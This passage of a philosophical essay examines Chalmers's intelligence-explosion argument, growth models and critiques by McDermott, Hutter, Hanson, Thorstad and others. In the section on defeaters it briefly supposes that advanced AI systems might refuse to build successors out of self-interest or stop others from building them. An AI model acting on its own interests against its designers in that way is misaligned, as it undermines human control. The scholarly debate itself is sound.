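4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. For step 2, Chalmers assumes that if one designer is more intelligent than another by δ, the first can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything the second can create. AI₀ was able to create AI₁, and AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so AI₁ can create AI₂, which is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃. The qualifier "absent defeaters" lets the argument conclude that each machine will create its successor, not just that it can.

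This assumption, called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Almost everything else in the induction follows from logic or definitions. A critic who expects AI+ but not AI++ therefore has to reject the thesis, reject step 3 or predict a defeater.

The induction doesn't establish how quickly the steps would happen, so to support "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do, and later steps should therefore take less time than the first. The thesis also doesn't have to hold for every possible machine, as long as there is one family of designs in which each machine can build a better member, and this continues for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

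The series could in principle start below the human level, with a limited program that is good at improving itself. Chalmers's example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber argued in the symposium that this work was already well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was cautious because nobody had come close to implementing the theory.

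### The superteacher

During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what is true of designing machines might also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

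A parody of Good's argument predicts that teachers will train ever better teachers until teaching ability explodes, but teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years without an explosion. The two arguments have the same form, so if Good's is better, the reason must lie in the facts about AI design. Chalmers found two weak points in the parody. Extending ordinary teacher training may never produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain probably also limits what any teacher can achieve.

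A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have, while AI designers can change both the hardware and the software. This difference removes one source of diminishing returns, but AI designers may face others.

### Four patterns of growth

Even if every machine builds a more intelligent one, intelligence may not rise much over the series. Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a sample threshold for AI++. The table shows how long the series takes to reach that threshold under four rules, starting from a level of 1.

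| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | about 13,800 | 49 |
| One-tenth of the starting level | 2 | 11 | 990 |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | 1.67 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

The first row is ordinary compound growth. The number of generations is the smallest *n* for which 1.1ⁿ is at least 100.

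The last row is Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns. Every machine is more intelligent than the one before, and the series goes on forever, but intelligence never rises past about 1.21. The percentage gains add up to 20%, so even with compounding the total stays below *e*⁰·², or about 1.22.

In the third row, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. They shrink slowly enough that the level has no upper limit. After *n* generations the level is about 1.05 × *n*⁰·¹, so doubling it takes about a thousand times as many generations. At one generation per second, reaching 100 would take about two trillion years.

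Unlimited growth is therefore not enough for the amplification premise, which sets a time limit of decades. If "decades" means thirty years, the machines in the first row have about seven months to produce each generation, and those in the second row have eleven days.

### McDermott on shrinking increments

McDermott (2012), in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, called the induction unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit, as in the last row of the table. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, under which a machine counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator by at least δ. If the first gain is 10% and the second only 5%, the second machine does not count as an AI₂, even though it improves on the first.

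The reply is correct about the logic. In McDermott's example, step 2 is false, so the example does not show that steps 1 to 3 can all be true without superintelligence arriving. McDermott had asked whether the increases add up to superintelligence. The definition of δ ensures that they do as long as the series continues, so the doubt is now whether it continues, which a definition cannot settle.

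Chalmers admits that a critic can still question step 2, and notes that he had discussed the possibility as "diminishing returns". So McDermott was right to worry about that step, though he was wrong to call the argument formally defective.

### Ratios, differences and rescaled measures

Chalmers first defines δ as a difference between two levels of intelligence. He then notes that someone might deny that any number of such steps adds up to AI++, and suggests treating δ as a ratio instead, with AI++ as a fixed multiple of the human level. In the second row of the table, each machine exceeds the last by the same amount, so the series satisfies step 2 if δ is a difference. But the percentage gain falls from 10% to about 0.1%, so it violates step 2 if δ is a ratio.

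Changing the scale has a similar effect. Suppose we leave the machines as they are but replace each intelligence score with its logarithm to base 10. A machine that scored 10 now scores 1, and one that scored 1,000 now scores 3, so a hundredfold gain becomes a threefold gain. Steady growth of 10% becomes a fixed step of about 0.04.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who largely agreed with Chalmers, gave an example in which changing the scale of intelligence produces an explosion. He imagined a world that consists only of chess games. Perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*, so the programs approach perfection at time 1 and nothing explodes. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, a program at 0.9 scores 10, a program at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes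 to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter considered the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.991 is only a tiny bit better than one at 0.99.

Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments about intelligence. This is reasonable, but our intuitions are mostly about which of two minds is more intelligent, and much less about the percentage difference between them. IQ scores can't supply that percentage, because they have no true zero. A person with an IQ of 110 is not 10% more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100, just as a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day.

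Rescaling intelligence does not change the order of the machines or what each of them can do. If the series levels off before any machine can cure a given disease, none of them will be able to cure it, whatever scale we choose. The disagreement between Chalmers and McDermott is easier to understand as one about what the later machines could do.

The complaint about human-centered scales comes from Dennett's *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). Chalmers's second reply was that the argument might also work on a less human-centered scale. Hutter describes a candidate he regards as objective, which scores an agent by how well it can be expected to achieve goals, averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

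On that measure, only AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest score. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that already scores more than 0.01 can never become a hundred times better. Hutter acknowledges that, at face value, this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. But he adds that tiny gains near the top could have very large effects, because they might decide which agent survives or gains power. He doubts that people are already close to the top, though he can't rule it out.

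The measure also involves human choices, since how simple an environment is depends on the language used to describe it. Still, it is a problem for Chalmers's second reply to Dennett, because proportionate growth must stop at some point on a leading scale that does not center on people.

### An explosion without general intelligence

Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is one quantity even in people, and a measure that works for people may not work for machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument with two more specific capacities:

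- *G* is a self-amplifying capacity. Systems that have more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with *G*.
- *H* is a capacity that people care about for its own sake or for its effects, such as doing science, waging war or making peace.

For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning. The argument needs a strong link between having *G* and being able to create it, and a weaker link between *G* and *H*.

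Chalmers calls the strong link "strict tracking". *G* strictly tracks another quantity *Q* if, whenever system *a* has more *G* than system *b*,

*Q(a)/Q(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)*

Here *Q* is the highest level of *G* that a system can create. Suppose people can build a machine with δ times their own *G*, where δ is more than 1. By strict tracking, the best machine that this first machine can build has at least δ times the *G* of the best machine people can build. So the second machine has at least δ² times the human level, the third at least δ³, and the *n*th at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, this again gives the first row of the table.

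The weaker relation is "loose tracking". *G* loosely tracks *H* if, for any level of *H*, there is some level of *G* above which every system has at least that much *H*. The increase in *H* may be much smaller than the increase in *G*. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold rise in *H* requires a thousandfold rise in *G*. If *G* rises 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if *H* rose in proportion to *G*.

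Loose tracking fails if *H* reaches a ceiling. For example, a perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe is easy to find, and once a player knows it, more *G* doesn't make them any better at the game.

*H* can also rise indirectly. Chalmers thinks it implausible that better designers are happier, but somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. In that case, an explosion in design ability could lead to an explosion in happiness, if the designers choose to create such systems.

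The restatement doesn't need a single number that covers all mental abilities, so a critic can no longer dismiss the argument by saying that general intelligence doesn't exist. It still needs the proportionality thesis, now in the form of the strict tracking requirement, and ratios of *G* still have to be meaningful. McDermott's worry about shrinking gains applies to *G* just as it did to intelligence.

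### Three kinds of obstacle

On Chalmers's analysis, a singularity requires a self-amplifying capacity, a link from that capacity to others, and systems that use their capacities. He calls the ways these conditions can fail structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively.

Structural obstacles could prevent self-amplification. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain in intelligence may lead to a smaller gain in the next generation. Chalmers considers the last of these, diminishing returns, the most serious. Designers might also get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this less likely because designs can vary in so many ways that some small change will usually be an improvement.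 Designers can also jump directly to a much different design, which he calls "hill-leaping", but only if they can recognize that it is promising without first building everything in between.

Correlation obstacles arise if *G* explodes but other abilities improve little as a result. Machines might become better and better programmers without getting much better at science or diplomacy. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly such abilities are linked, though he expects enough links to make an explosion interesting. In 2010 there was little evidence on this question, because no machine was very good at more than a narrow range of tasks.

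### Uneven abilities in 2026

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the AI model of his employer Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

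Earlier the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. So Claude could help settle the most famous open problem in mathematics, even though a current Claude model fell short of the professional on more than half of these projects.

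The unevenness appears even within the proof. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is why many psychologists believe in general intelligence. Chalmers warned that this might not hold for machines, and these results support his warning. They also make his three levels hard to apply, because it is not obvious whether a system with this profile is above or below the most intelligent human. The version with *G* and *H* fits such a system better.

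But the gap doesn't show that there is a correlation obstacle. Loose tracking allows *H* to lag far behind *G*. Ability at freelance work is also rising fast, since the best system scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when the index appeared in October 2025. The rise doesn't show that loose tracking holds either, because human engineers and growing computing power contributed to it, and two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. No pair of scores could refute loose tracking, because its definition puts no limit on how much *G* a given level of *H* may require. The scores are more useful as evidence about timing.

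It also matters whether designing AI is more like proving theorems or freelance work. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a system can try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that work. Some parts of AI design are like this, such as making a program run faster. In other parts, testing one idea takes a long and expensive training run, and people may disagree about whether the result is better. If most AI design is of the second kind, skill at mathematics is a poor guide to *G*.

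### Defeaters and resource limits

The third kind of obstacle, the manifestation obstacle, covers the defeaters. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. For example, governments may forbid AI+. AI+ systems may also refuse to create successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they realize that creating successors isn't in their interest. They might also stop others from creating them.

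Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ with a strong desire for more intelligent successors is enough to start an explosion if it is the first AI+. If it comes later, existing AI+ systems may be able to control it.

He was less sure that governments would step in. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the government would not prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Hutter also considered disinclination the most likely defeater, though still not very likely. He compared the difficulty of resisting market forces to the slow progress of climate negotiations.

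The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that one defeater is predictable. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, on which advanced civilizations would run so many simulations of people that most people are simulated. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. He concluded that they will probably destroy us before we build AI++ and become a threat to them.

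Chalmers had some sympathy for the simulation argument but doubted that our creators would shut the simulation down early. He expected superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterward, much as scientists leave a program running overnight. An unobserved simulation poses little danger to its creators, so they have little reason to stop it. Prinz's argument depends on guesses about the creators' motives, and Chalmers's guess is at least as good. Prinz also thought that disease, environmental damage or weapons might wipe us out first. Chalmers simply replied that his conclusion holds only if there are no such defeaters.

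That reply is fair for disasters, which have nothing to do with whether intelligence can amplify itself, but less fair for resource limits, which Chalmers also lists among the defeaters. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or some other resource. If running out of resources counts as a defeater, the condition "absent defeaters" excludes the most common reason such loops end.

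Suppose, for example, that machines can always become 10% more intelligent, but that each gain costs twice as much as the last. Reaching a hundred times the starting level takes 49 generations, and the last one costs about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) times as much as the first. If the first costs a million dollars, the last costs more than a million times the yearly output of the world economy. One could call this diminishing returns, since a fixed budget buys less and less intelligence, in which case the amplification premise is false. One could equally call it a shortage of money, in which case the premise is true but a defeater stops the series.

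If every resource limit counts as a defeater, the conclusion is therefore much weaker, because rising resource needs could never count as evidence against it. The premise is stronger if it assumes only resources that the machines could realistically obtain. Chalmers argues for something like this stronger claim. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and AI+ systems to find new ways to exploit energy. But he doesn't estimate the resources each generation would need.

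### Speed as a substitute

Chalmers has a second argument in case gains in intelligence do diminish. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He suggests that such a being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, or even mice. Since McDermott accepted that AI+ is possible, Chalmers thinks speed and numbers alone could bring us close to a singularity.

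Hutter's commentary gives reasons to be careful here. He considers three cases:

- If a mind and its whole environment run faster by the same factor, nothing changes from the inside. The mind makes the same decisions, and only an outside clock shows the difference.
- If only the environment runs faster, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.
- If only the mind runs faster, it has more time to think about each observation. Its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to what it can work out from a fixed amount of information.

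The machines in Chalmers's example are in the third situation. The Manhattan Project needed factories and experiments as well as ideas. To finish in a second, it would have to run about 160 million times as fast, and faster thinking would not make uranium easier to purify. Faster thinking would help most in mathematics and programming, where thinkers can test ideas inside a computer.

Hutter also doubts that adding individuals always helps. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality. He also finds an intelligence explosion implausible if total computing power stays fixed, even if the programs keep improving.

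He adds that an explosion might be hard to recognize. Outsiders would see machines working too fast to follow, and the machines' messages might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed information does. Chalmers thinks that outsiders would at least notice physical effects, and that insiders would notice that some processes around them had not sped up. He suggests distinguishing speed from intelligence by separating faster hardware from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as "intelligence".

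### Hanson and the Flynn effect

The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and technology have made civilization far more capable. Hanson thought such trends alone would lead to superintelligence.

Chalmers answered that IQ gains of three points per decade are too slow. They would add 90 points in 300 years, giving the average person an IQ of 190 by today's standards. About one person in a billion reaches that score now, if scores follow the usual bell curve. It is roughly the boundary of AI+ and far below AI++. The trend resembles the second row of the table, with a fixed step in each period and no feedback.

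Hanson's argument is stronger when applied to civilization as a whole. Chalmers cites Hanson's observation that over the last 100,000 years our collective abilities have grown by roughly the gap between mice and people. Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for expecting that much growth within a few centuries. But growth has accelerated before. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution.

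These figures are a reason to take another acceleration seriously, but they measure economic output, not the intelligence of any person or machine. A civilization can become much richer without producing individuals far more intelligent than their ancestors. Chalmers's conclusion is about such individuals, so it isn't as weak as Hanson suggests.

### The thesis that nobody examined

The case for this growth still depends on the proportionality thesis, for which Chalmers gives only a short argument. He says that small differences in people's design ability lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. So a 10% increase in intelligence might well lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation more than 10% better.

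The example shows that a small advantage can decide whether someone has an important idea at all. But the example is about how important people's designs are, while the thesis is about how intelligent those designs are, and Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing. The two people in the example also face the same problems, whereas each generation in a series of machines faces the problems the previous one left unsolved, which may be harder.

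In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis and on the "structure of intelligence space", meaning which minds are possible and how easily a designer can get from one to another. He called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on either. The philosopher David Thorstad later examined the thesis and argued that it assumes more growth than the evidence supports.

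## Can intelligence grow fast enough for long enough?

Most earlier critics of the singularity doubted that machines could match people, or that "intelligence" names one measurable thing. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines could match people and that intelligence can be measured, and questions the growth rates instead. To surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, machines would have to improve quickly and keep improving until their intelligence had multiplied many times over. Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom give far too little reason to expect this.

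### Modes of growth

People usually measure growth as a percentage, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. By this measure, exponential growth is steady, and only growth faster than exponential counts as accelerating. The table compares four modes of growth that all start at a level of 1 and initially grow by 2% a year.

| Mode | Rule | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
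|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same amount every year | 50 years | about 50,000 years |
| Exponential | The same percentage every year | 35 years | almost 350 years |
| Hyperbolic | The percentage rises in proportion to the level | 25 years | just under 50 years |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | Nearly exponential at first, then levels off | 35 years | never |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at year 50, while exponential growth always stays finite but can still be fast. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a thousandfold in only 20 years.

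The exponential and logistic curves start with the same doubling time, so an observer who saw only the first few decades could not tell them apart. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a famous 1960 model, it reached infinity by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion. Anyone predicting a singularity therefore needs evidence that fast growth will last, as Theodore Modis had already argued in the Springer volume.

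Thorstad notes that Chalmers models exponential growth, while most other authors have something faster in mind. In a 2025 interview on Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that accelerating growth typically means hyperbolic growth. Chalmers's sample threshold for superintelligence was a hundred times the human level, within decades. Reaching that in thirty years takes growth at a constant rate of about 17% a year, or a doubling every four and a half years. Thorstad's criticism that hyperbolic growth would be extreme therefore applies more to Bostrom and Solomonoff than to Chalmers. His doubts about whether growth can last apply to all three.

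### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, so its proponents need correspondingly strong evidence. This argument is reasonable against hyperbolic growth but less persuasive against the slower growth that Chalmers needs, because computer hardware has already grown that fast for half a century. By Thorstad's own figures, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many.

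He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back: the easy fish go first, and the later ones take longer to catch. His data come from several fields:

- American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after inflation.
- Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
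- Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put in far more labor and money.

Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with machines would not replenish the supply of easily found ideas, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

The semiconductor figure is the most relevant to AI, but it weakens the case for rapid growth less than it seems to. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years, so the period contains 21 or 22 doublings. The effort required rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. If computers do the research, as Solomonoff supposed, each doubling of capacity also doubles the workforce. The next doubling then takes 57% as long, even though it requires 14% more work. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series takes about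 4.7 years, compared with four years if ideas never got harder to find.

The 4.7-year figure is not credible, because the calculation leaves out factories and money and assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. But it does show that growth can be hyperbolic even while research productivity falls. The question is whether ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

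Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, they can never make the whole more than ten times faster. Even a thousandfold speedup of that nine-tenths makes the whole process only about 9.9 times faster. Better hardware requires mines, manufacturing plants and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This objection is strong against an intelligence explosion within days but much weaker against one within decades, because there would be time to build plants or find methods that avoid the slow step.

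His fourth reason is physical limits, which he again illustrates with chips. Packing in more transistors requires more energy and risks overheating the circuit, new plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. He reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it already had. These facts make it unlikely that this one technology will keep improving at its old rate, but they don't show how intelligent a machine could be when all such improvement stops.

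Thorstad's last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. If intelligence instead rises in proportion to computing power, then computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks anyone who claims this to explain what they mean by "intelligent".

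### What chess ratings measure

The evidence from chess and Go depends on how playing strength is measured. Players in both games have Elo ratings, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and both descriptions are correct.

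Thorstad had invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially. One such measure is the odds of winning. Another is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the tasks an AI system can be expected to complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Ord says that time horizons on routine professional computer work have grown exponentially or perhaps faster in recent years. But he warns against reading much into this, because the measure resembles mean time between failures in engineering, which goes to infinity when a machine stops making mistakes. A system could reach that point on a narrow set of tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

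Thorstad's fifth reason is therefore weaker than the uniform record suggests. It still has some force, because rescaling the ratings doesn't change how much computing power a given gain in chess requires, and nobody has shown that a machine ten times more likely to win at chess would be ten times better at designing chess programs.

### Which of these are defeaters?

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", so an obstacle that counts as a defeater wouldn't refute it, but few of Thorstad's objections are defeaters. Chalmers classed diminishing returns as a structural obstacle, and if ideas become hard enough to find, the amplification premise is false. Laws of physics that cap intelligence are also structural obstacles. If the machines improve mainly by adding computing power, a weak link between computing power and performance is a failure of amplification. Otherwise, it resembles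 what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle. Only shortages of energy, money or materials, which appear among both the bottlenecks and the physical limits, are on Chalmers's list of defeaters. The burden of proof isn't an obstacle, since it concerns only what we should believe.

### Turing and the first computers

Thorstad makes two criticisms of Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person, the only example Chalmers gave to support the proportionality thesis.

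One limitation is that the example covers only a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available and no resource had run short. A skeptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later.

The other objection is that Chalmers shifts between intelligence and the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the example purely in terms of design ability, as he did with his capacity *G*, but Thorstad thinks this fails too. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since his achievements suggest it was huge.

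The restatement at least removes the confusion between two abilities, so the locality objection is more damaging. One favorable case from the 1940s can't support a thesis about dozens of generations of machines.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a more explicit model:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that a machine designs its own improvements, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom assumes instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The rate of change is then *I* ÷ (1/*I*), or *I*², which gives hyperbolic growth. By Thorstad's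 account, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (Under a pure *I*² law the first doubling would take nine months. The shorter figure fits a version in which outside researchers keep contributing as well.)

Bostrom appeals to Moore's law and software progress to argue that recalcitrance should fall. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity must halve over the same period. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since semiconductor research needed 18 times as much by the end, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

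For hardware, that conclusion doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance, which measures effort per unit of improvement rather than per doubling. Effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors added each year rose more than a millionfold, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. On these figures, recalcitrance falls roughly as *I* to the power −0.8 instead of −1, so the rate of change grows as *I* to the power 1.8, which is still hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case against the formula therefore depends almost entirely on his other answer, that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. That answer is stronger, because Bostrom uses data about chips to support a premise about minds.

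Bostrom also suggested several ways progress might suddenly become easier. Engineers might simplify the first brain emulation, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these could bring gains but sees no reason to expect them to add up to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. He was too dismissive of the library, since training on vast amounts of text became one of the main sources of progress in AI. But a system can absorb the existing stock of human writing only once, so this is a poor model for sustained growth. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that general reasoning might improve rapidly once it was good enough to improve itself. Thorstad says that these suggestions restate the hope behind the hypothesis,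 and he is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for them.

### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, replied to the skeptics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis, which keeps the ambitious growth assumptions, from a weak one that assumes less. They argue the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety.

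Ord gives a reason to share the worry even if growth is not hyperbolic. Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of new capabilities, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce safety-relevant changes in a short time.

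In the 2025 interview, Thorstad called the weak hypothesis "an entirely different claim" and said that people, whom he did not name, use the word "weak" to back away from their earlier claims. He said the weak hypothesis omits both the acceleration and the growth to orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence, and that its proponents cite no earlier source for the definition.

Some of the weaker claims that Thorstad calls a retreat have earlier sources. Chalmers defined a singularity in 2012 as a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which requires speed but not acceleration. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguished a weak singularity, in which machines exceed human intelligence, from a strong one, in which their intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Anyone who gives up hyperbolic growth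 but keeps superintelligence therefore holds Chalmers's position, and Thorstad has no grounds to call that a retreat. His complaint is fair when someone gives up superintelligence as well, because that abandons Chalmers's conclusion.

### The growth model

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, with a model adapted from the economics of innovation. Ord sets out the basic form of such models, which have four steps:

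1. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
2. The rate of improvement depends on research labor, *L*, and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find: *dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*. Here *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.
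3. Once machines do all the research, labor is the computing power available, *C*, times the efficiency of the software: *L = C × A*.
4. If *C* stays fixed, substituting step 3 into step 2 shows that the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A^(λ−β)*.

The type of growth depends on the sign of *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is larger, each improvement speeds up the next and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If *β* is larger, growth slows even though machines do all the work. The model already includes Thorstad's fishing pond as *β*, so pointing to the pond cannot refute the model.

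Researchers often express the comparison as a ratio, *r = λ/β*, called the returns to research. This is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the effort going into algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles their quality. A feedback loop can speed itself up only if *r* is above 1. The semiconductor data imply a *β* of about 0.19, so if *λ* were 1, *r* would be about 5.

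Estimates for software are lower and less certain. One estimate that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use, for linear programming (a mathematical method for problems such as scheduling airline crews), has a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42. That range includes both growth that fizzles out and an explosion. 80,000 Hours reports that the value could be below one but has a good chance of being above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes the picture as mixed, but says returns could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

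Even a value above 1 may not produce much acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which *λ* − *β* is 0.39. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, making it roughly 360 times better. If the difference were only 0.1, software quality would have to double 33 times, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement. Software may reach its limits long before that. For this reason, Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes both the returns to research and the distance to the ultimate limits of software as parameters.

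### Copies of a researcher

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of artificial researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. Critics object that copies of an AI system lack the different training and ideas that separate people bring. Kirk-Giannini responds by imagining a laboratory that can duplicate its best engineer. The copies start with the same ideas, but they can retrain and develop new ones. If the laboratory hires instead, it has to take less and less talented people, so copying may work at least as well as hiring.

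That is convincing for a few copies. It is less convincing for a field staffed by a million Avas, because they would all share the same blind spots and much of science depends on people who disagree. The objection supports a lower *λ* but doesn't show that *λ* is below *β*. No one has measured either value for such a workforce, because none has existed for long enough.

A deeper problem concerns what the model measures. If *A* is efficiency, its growth produces more researchers, or cheaper ones, but not more intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats this as a kind of lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent. If that turned out to be very hard, though, the result would be an enormous number of average researchers, which is not what Good or Chalmers predicted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*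 (2026) makes the same criticism of this family of models, which put all research into one quantity and so ignore the difference between doing a task more cheaply and doing a task that was previously impossible. The strong returns the model needs are easiest to defend for efficiency, but the conclusion philosophers have argued about concerns capability.

### The length of a cycle

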